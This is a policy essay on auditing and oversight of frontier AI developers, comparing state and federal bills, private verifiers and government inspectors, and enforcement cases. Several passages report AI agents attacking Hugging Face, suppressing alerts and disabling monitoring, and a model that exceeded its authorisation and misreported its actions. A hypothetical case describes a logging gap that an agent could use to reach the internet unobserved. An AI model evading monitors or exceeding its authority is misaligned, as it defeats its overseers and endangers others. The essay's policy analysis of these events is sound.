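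Its successor, SB 53, originally included a lighter version of the audit, which would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor to check whether they were following their own safety rules. Legislators removed this requirement in early September 2025, about a week before the final vote. Technology companies had long argued that such audits were too burdensome, and the amendment made the bill easier to pass and sign, although it is hard to say which objection was decisive. The law kept two of the three tools that California's expert report had set out that summer, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, but not compulsory third-party assessment. Large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but they are not required to use any.

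Much the same happened in New York. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the RAISE Act originally included an audit requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiation heavily influenced by the industry.

Illinois kept its audit requirement in the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state law to mandate independent audits of frontier developers. The law covers those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, and from 1 January 2028 they must have an outside body audit their compliance every year. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes, so a customer who relied on a false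 audit could not sue under it.

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill, but three technology trade groups opposed it, arguing that compulsory audits were premature because there were no certified auditors, settled methods or agreed safety standards. The NYU centre replies that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law will encourage people to build the missing expertise. It also points out that the audit is modest because it only reviews compliance.

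Few people will train as auditors before there are paying clients, so waiting for a mature profession could mean waiting indefinitely. But a first audit without settled methods may be shallow, and the developer can make it shallower by promising little in its framework. The NYU centre quotes one such promise, "we may also solicit external expert input", which no auditor could find a company to have breached. The centre suggests that the state publish guidance on what an adequate audit involves, and that other states set minimum standards for the frameworks themselves.

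### The proposals compared

Several proposals made by December 2026 would go further than Illinois. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three federal bills in the table. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Check on developers | What the government could do | Position in December 2026 |
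|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts bill | Evaluations every four months | Require the evaluations | Proposed |
| California governor's plan | Independent monitors | Enforce safety standards and shut systems down in an emergency | A plan, announced in November |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but set no binding safety standards | Proposed, with no Republican formally behind the new version |
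| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Refuse a licence, without which a developer could not release an advanced model | Introduced on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, testing models before internal use or release | Set safety standards, block a release, limit how fast capabilities grow, and require human oversight of AI research | Discussion draft with one Republican backer; most measures would start after 18 months |

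The timing of a check matters as much as who carries it out. A model released at a random point in the year waits six months on average for a yearly audit, and two months for an evaluation held every four months. Only a test before release avoids this wait, and only the SAFE draft clearly applies such a test to models that a company uses internally. That would have been relevant to the Hugging Face attack, in which an unreleased model did most of the damage. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three, but see its 18-month delay as its biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the system for testing models would not exist yet.

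The July version of the FRONTIER Act shows in more detail how private auditing under public supervision might work. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years would need a yearly audit of its compliance with its own framework, as in Illinois. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending would also have to hire a government-licensed verification organisation. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time, and would judge whether the company's precautions were good enough as well as whether it had followed its rules.

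Suppose the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The bill would then work as follows:

1. The verifier tells the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.
2. The Secretary can issue a provisional order that suspends the model's development, release or internal use. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first. The order expires after 45 days.
3. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. Renewing it takes a fresh finding.
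4. The company can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to a federal court in Washington.
5. Breaking an order costs up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully is a crime.

This avoids letting a private company ban a competitor's product, since the verifier only gives a warning. The weak point is the test the verifier would apply. The July bill defined adequate precautions as those that make a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier would therefore have to estimate a model's benefits as well as its risk, and a developer could defend a riskier model by promising larger benefits. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree, and a developer would have reason to hire the more optimistic one.

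The July version would also have banned states from imposing their own duties on audits, safety disclosure and incident reporting. The ban was aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois, and might have ended the country's only compulsory audit law before the first audit took place. The revised version drops the ban.

### Private auditors or government inspectors?

Supporters of private auditing say government is too slow for AI. Andrew Freedman heads Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verifiers. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, he argues that writing perfect rules and then freezing them will not work. He wants a competitive market of verifiers who answer for real-world results. Competing firms could try different methods, and could pay enough to hire people who would not work for a government salary.

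Competition helps only if the customers want what the public wants. When plants in Gujarat chose their auditors, the market rewarded those who reported compliance. Government licences could exclude the worst verifiers, but a mildly lenient verifier might keep its licence for years. Freedman's market would work much better if the regulator assigned the verifiers and checked a sample of their work. The July FRONTIER bill provided for neither, as far as its published summary shows. It would have required the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the AI industry.

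Government inspectors do not need to please a client. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), in comments on a proposed federal framework, notes that because there are only about five frontier developers, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than building a new private profession. It also warns that a rule requiring government tests is only as strong as CAISI's staff and tools.

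The number of testing teams a government needs depends heavily on what the law covers, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose five developers each release four major models a year, and one team needs 20 business days to test each model. That is 400 team-days of work, which two teams could finish in a year of 250 working days if the releases were evenly spaced. If inspectors also had to test five internal versions for every release, as a rule like SAFE's might require, the work would rise to 2,400 team-days and require ten teams. Launches tend to cluster, so the real number would be higher. A government that already has a testing institute could realistically find two expert teams, but finding ten would be difficult, and until it did, it would have to delay launches or shorten the tests.

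Banks have both private auditors and government inspectors, and in March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank failed despite both. Its auditor, KPMG, had approved its accounts two weeks earlier, but an audit of accounts does not assess whether a bank's strategy is safe. Examiners from the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, did consider that question and had powers to act on what they found. They identified many of the bank's weaknesses, but 31 of their findings were still open when it collapsed, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its supervisors had not made the bank fix the problems quickly enough. An Illinois auditor will be in a similar position to KPMG, and may truthfully certify that a developer followed its framework, only for a disaster to follow soon afterwards that the framework did not cover.

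Direct inspection also gives a few people a great deal of power. Under the SAFE draft, CAISI could limit how quickly a company's models improve and could in effect forbid fully automated AI research. Those powers may be sensible in an emergency, but an official could also use them to punish a company that had criticised the president, or to help one whose owner was a friend. Under the July version of FRONTIER, the Commerce Secretary would have chosen the main regulator alone, although the president appoints the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. That would have been an odd way to fill one of the most important posts in AI, though *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* suggests it may have been a drafting accident.

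Private verifiers reduce this danger only slightly, since the government would decide who gets a licence. Time limits, written reasons and quick access to a court reduce it more, and the July bill had all three. A system in which government staff run the tests could include them just as easily.

For the next few years, the best arrangement is probably to split the work between government testers and private auditors. Government testers would examine each model's most dangerous abilities, which may require classified information about weapons. Private auditors, assigned by the regulator, would do the slower work of checking how each company runs itself. The EU's power to bring in its own experts when a developer's evidence is inadequate would be worth copying, because it gives companies a reason to cooperate with the private auditor first. If there were fifty frontier developers instead of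 five, the government would have to leave more of the testing to private firms.

### Who would capture whom?

Regulatory capture is when a regulator ends up serving the industry it oversees. In AI, people use the phrase for two nearly opposite complaints. One is that leading developers ask for regulation because they can afford to comply and their smaller rivals can't. Axios reported that Sacks applied the phrase in this sense to the plan for binding rules that Anthropic's Dario Amodei published in November.

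The complaint fits some proposals better than others. The Illinois audit applies only above $500 million in revenue, and even a $1 million audit would cost a company of that size 0.2% of its revenue, so the requirement does little to keep out start-ups. A licensing system like MONITOR's is more open to abuse. An established company knows the officials, has been through the process before, and can suggest technical requirements that match its own methods. The accord carries a similar risk because its six signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety, and companies outside the group may later have to follow them.

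The other complaint is that developers use their influence to keep the rules weak. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. Hashim favours strong regulation, and Anthropic could still change the draft, but the objection is specific enough to check against the text.

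The record so far better supports the complaint about weak rules. New York lost its audit requirement after industry exerted heavy influence, and the federal review period shrank from 90 days to 30 after industry objected. California lost its audit requirement too, though the cause is less certain. Nobody has yet shown that a frontier AI law drove a small competitor out of business, but the laws are too new for this to be strong evidence. Legislators could guard against both kinds of influence by keeping revenue thresholds for the costly duties and having people with no stake in a developer write the standards that auditors apply.

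## What makes a developer act on what scrutineers find?

Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring. The employees seem to have been right, and the executives could have fixed the problem, but they kept the tests going. A developer may not act on a correct warning, even one that reaches people who can fix the problem, if doing so would delay a launch.

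Leaving conscience aside, a company gains by fixing a problem when

cost of the fix < chance of a penalty for ignoring it × size of the penalty.

Fines alone often fail this test. A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in about $27 million a day. If delaying one model costs it a tenth of that, or $2.7 million a day, California's maximum penalty of $1 million would justify a delay of about nine hours, even if the company were certain to pay. The maximum EU fine of $300 million would justify 11 days if the company thought it had a one-in-ten chance of paying. Longer delays would require some other pressure, or executives who care about the danger itself.

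### Pressures and the conditions they need

| Pressure | When it works | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | A report names companies and compares them on something people care about | A company may fix only what the report measured |
| Customers | Buyers understand the finding and can switch to another product | The danger falls on other people, or every product shares it |
| Insurers | The company needs cover, and an insurer can refuse it or charge more while a flaw remains | The policy excludes AI, or nobody can estimate the risk |
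| Public purchasing | The government buys enough to matter and writes the requirement into the contract | Officials waive the requirement for a product they want |
| Courts | Someone with a right to sue can show that the company broke a legal duty | A case takes years and usually starts after the harm |
| Regulators | The law clearly covers the company, and officials check whether it complies | The company decides for itself that the law does not apply |

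Insurers and government buyers could press developers to fix problems before anyone gets hurt. An insurer could read a developer's audit report and charge a higher premium until the developer fixed the problems in it. This works only if the policy covers AI, and some insurers have asked governments about excluding it. Brundage and colleagues want governments to approve or reject those requests quickly, and to require frontier companies that sell to the state to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. They would also make audits a condition of public contracts, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defence.

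Two of the group work for the AI Underwriting Company, which would benefit from more demand for such insurance. The group recommends both ideas without claiming that either has already changed a frontier developer's conduct. Insurance would probably work better for common accidents, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, than for catastrophes. An insurer can use past claims to price cover for common accidents, but it has no claims history for catastrophes and might be unable to pay for one. A public contract may affect only the product that the government buys, so a developer could have that version audited carefully and leave its internal models unchanged.

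### Naming companies in public

The best-known test of whether publicity makes developers act concerns software that guesses from a photograph whether someone is male or female. In 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++, on photographs of members of parliament. They chose the photographs so that women and people with darker skin were well represented. All three products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The researchers sent the companies their findings privately in December 2017 and named the companies publicly in February 2018.

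For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Buolamwini and Raji repeated the test on the same photographs in August 2018. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap between worst and best group, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
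| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

IBM released a new version 66 days after the private notice, and the other two companies took just over six months. All three companies' error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, while their rates for lighter-skinned men, which were already very low, hardly changed.

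The comparison is limited because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved just as quickly from a worse start. Buolamwini and Raji also chose the two companies deliberately rather than at random. Amazon was selling face recognition to the police, and Kairos had responded publicly to the first audit, so it had felt some of the pressure without being a target. The evidence that the audit caused the improvement comes mainly from the companies it named. IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their updates, and the largest gains were for the group it had highlighted.

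IBM's update also shows why an outsider should check a developer's fix. On its own copy of the test, IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, but Buolamwini and Raji measured 17%. IBM had counted only the answers its software gave with more than 99% confidence.

Later evidence suggests that publicity gets developers to act, but narrowly. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Microsoft's and Amazon's systems both had their smallest accuracy gaps between groups in guessing gender, the task on which outsiders had publicly audited them. Both companies had released updates after the audit results came out. The gaps were larger on tasks that had attracted less attention, so the companies may have fixed only what the auditors measured.

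Fixing the face software also made it more accurate overall, so the companies had a commercial reason to do it. Fixing a model that deceives its testers may instead take months of work and delay its launch. In July 2026, FAR.AI published a comparison of how hard four leading models are to jailbreak. It could provide newer evidence by repeating the test and adding some developers it had not named before, which would be much the same experiment on frontier AI. It could improve on the original experiment by also testing the unnamed developers at the start and keeping those results private.

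### A law that employers could decide didn't apply

New York City tried making publicity a legal requirement. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check the tools for race and sex bias every year. Employers must post a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool. Job seekers could then avoid employers with biased software, which would give employers a reason to choose fairer products.

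For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students posed as job seekers and searched for these documents at 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because the law covers software only if it "substantially assists" or replaces a person's judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. For example, two companies might buy the same program for ranking applicants. One automatically interviews the top 20, so it needs an audit. The other doesn't need one because it tells its recruiters to give the score no more weight than experience, though only the company knows how much weight they really give it.

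When the students found no audit, nobody outside the company could tell whether the employer had no such software, had decided that its software fell outside the law, had never heard of the law, or had commissioned an audit and hidden the result. The study's title refers to this uncertainty. The city kept no central register of audits, and enforcement relied on complaints from applicants, who would seldom know that a program had scored them.

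Employers also had a reason to hide a bad result. Local Law 144 doesn't forbid biased software, but federal discrimination law may. Investigators often use a rule of thumb that a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. If a program passes 50% of men, it should pass at least 40% of women. Nearly every posted audit met this standard. The software may have been fair, or employers with worse figures may not have posted theirs. The fine for one continuing violation could reach $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A discrimination case could cost far more, so a lawyer might reasonably have advised a client to risk the fine.

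The city did little to discourage that gamble. The state comptroller examined the city's enforcement up to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17. The staff also made test calls to the city's helpline, and 75% of them never reached the responsible department. That department had not consulted the city's technology office about possible violations.

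The city accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations and promised to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their software where appropriate. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) told clients to expect tougher enforcement from the department, which had a new commissioner, a larger budget and a division for research and analysis. More staff should improve the inspections, but they can't remove the employers' discretion. The city could limit that discretion by requiring every large employer to file a short statement of which hiring software it uses and why the law does or doesn't apply. This would give inspectors a claim to check, since a missing web page doesn't show whether an employer has broken the law.

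Frontier AI laws share some of this weakness. Under California's SB 53, the developer is the first to judge whether an incident is serious enough to report. Illinois will instead decide which developers need an audit mainly by their revenue, which would be much harder for a company to reinterpret.

### The model OpenAI did not release

Sometimes a company acts before any outsider forces it to. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The company's own researchers had raised concerns during testing (The News International, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*, 2026), and the model had been due to appear in ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex the next month. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's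 head of safety, said it had done worse than the previous model in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do and the other of whether it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, 2026).

OpenAI acted on this warning after ignoring an internal one earlier in the year. Public information does not show why, but there are two plausible explanations. The form of the evidence may have helped. The earlier warning was a judgement that monitoring was inadequate, and acting on it meant adding protection against something that had not yet happened. The September results compared two models on the same tests, shortly before a decision that somebody had to make anyway. OpenAI may also have acted because its agents had attacked Hugging Face in the meantime, and another accident caused by a model that exceeded its authority would have been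 very hard to excuse.

The decision also set OpenAI back less than abandoning a model might suggest, because it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. Still, it is an example of a developer giving up a planned launch because of a safety test. We can't tell from it how often developers do this, because a company that got similar results and launched anyway would be unlikely to announce it.

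### California goes to court

California began investigating OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about their safety. Bonta wants a judge to declare the company a public nuisance, order it to change its practices, and make it give up any profits from the risky practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

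These remain allegations, because in early December the case was less than three weeks old, too soon for a trial. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the attack, including an independent one.

The lawsuit shows how an older, more general law can cover conduct that SB 53 misses. California had decided that the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, but a public-nuisance claim doesn't depend on that threshold. The remedy could also matter more than a fine. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would affect its work every day, so the company couldn't treat it as a cost of doing business, as it might a $1 million penalty.

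But Bonta's complaint also draws on OpenAI's own disclosures. It cites the company's October report that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its finding, in a research paper, that more capable models are harder to supervise. Using such admissions is fair, since the public has an interest in what they reveal, but other developers' lawyers may now advise their clients to publish less. The New York employers who kept quiet about their audits faced a similar choice. This is less of a risk with required disclosures than with voluntary ones, because a company can't avoid a lawsuit by withholding what the law requires it to publish.

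Ignoring a warning can also create legal risk. In the press release *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, Florida's attorney general accuses OpenAI and Sam Altman of ignoring safety warnings from inside and outside the company. A scrutineer who puts a finding in writing, with the date and the recipient's name, therefore gives the company a reason to act even if no regulator is involved.

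### Following one fault from hand to hand

Many findings lead to change only when more than one scrutineer is involved, because the person who notices a fault may be unable to prove it or make anyone fix it. An invented case shows where handing a finding from one scrutineer to another can fail.

An engineer at a California developer, Company A, notices that the software that records its AI agents' actions stops recording for up to a minute whenever an agent restarts. An agent could use that minute to reach the internet unobserved, though none has so far. The software is free and publicly available, and two other developers, B and C, use it too.

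**Inside the company.** The engineer tells a manager, who says the repair can wait until after the next launch. If the engineer is one of SB 53's "covered employees", they can use the company's anonymous channel and will receive monthly updates. The law requires the company to keep the engineer informed but not to reach a decision, so the company can truthfully report in an update that nobody has done anything. An amendment could require a named executive to accept or reject each serious report in writing, with reasons, within, say, 30 days. Under a comparable rule in American aviation, the Secretary of Transportation must answer each recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board within 90 days and explain any refusal.

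**From the engineer to the state.** Unless Company A's safety framework promises complete records, SB 53 probably won't protect the engineer, because it would be hard to call a one-minute gap that has hurt nobody a catastrophic risk. Senator Grassley's bill might, because its threshold is lower. OpenAI's proposal to make monitoring compulsory during training and evaluation might help more, since a gap in the monitoring could then be a violation in itself. The engineer could also file a report on the state's incident website. Officials may choose not to review reports from the public, but they too should have to answer them.

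**From the state to the auditor.** Suppose the attorney general's staff believe the engineer but can't test the software. Company A's external auditor could test it, but SB 53 allows officials to share reports with other parts of government and doesn't list private auditors. The auditor works to a scope it agreed with the company, and may never ask about restarts. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a licensed verifier could read the company's unredacted records at any time and might come across the engineer's complaint. It would be more reliable to let the regulator add questions to an audit without explaining why. These questions should be broad, such as whether the activity records are complete, because the company might work out who had complained from a question about restarts.

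**From the auditor to Company B.** The auditor finds the gap, and Company A repairs its own copy of the software. The auditor also works for Company B and realises that B has the same fault, but its confidentiality agreement with A prevents it from saying so. The FRONTIER Act's duty to notify the government within 72 hours wouldn't apply, because no catastrophe is imminent. Brundage and colleagues would send full audit reports to regulators in some cases, which would at least let an official see that the fault lies in shared software. A quicker solution would be a standard clause in audit contracts that lets the auditor warn the software's makers and other users once Company A has had a fixed time to make repairs, without naming A or describing anything else it saw there.

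The coordination centre that Longpre and colleagues proposed could pass the warning on to every user of the recording software. At Company C, though, the security team and the research team each assume that the other maintains the software. The volunteers who wrote it can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. Sidhu and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in detecting incidents, whose signs may be scattered among model developers, cloud providers and app makers, so that no single organisation sees them all. The law could require each frontier developer to name one person to receive such warnings and tell the centre whether the company has made the repair, doesn't need it, or refuses to make it.

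A duty to respond would have drawbacks at every stage. Companies and officials already receive mistaken and duplicate reports, and answering each one could take time away from repairs. They could answer duplicates together, and the duty could cover only reports that identify a system and describe a fault clearly enough for someone else to look for it. Lawyers would also draft some of the refusals, knowing that these might be used in a lawsuit. The next scrutineer would still learn from a guarded refusal that the company had received the warning, who had rejected it, and which reason to check.
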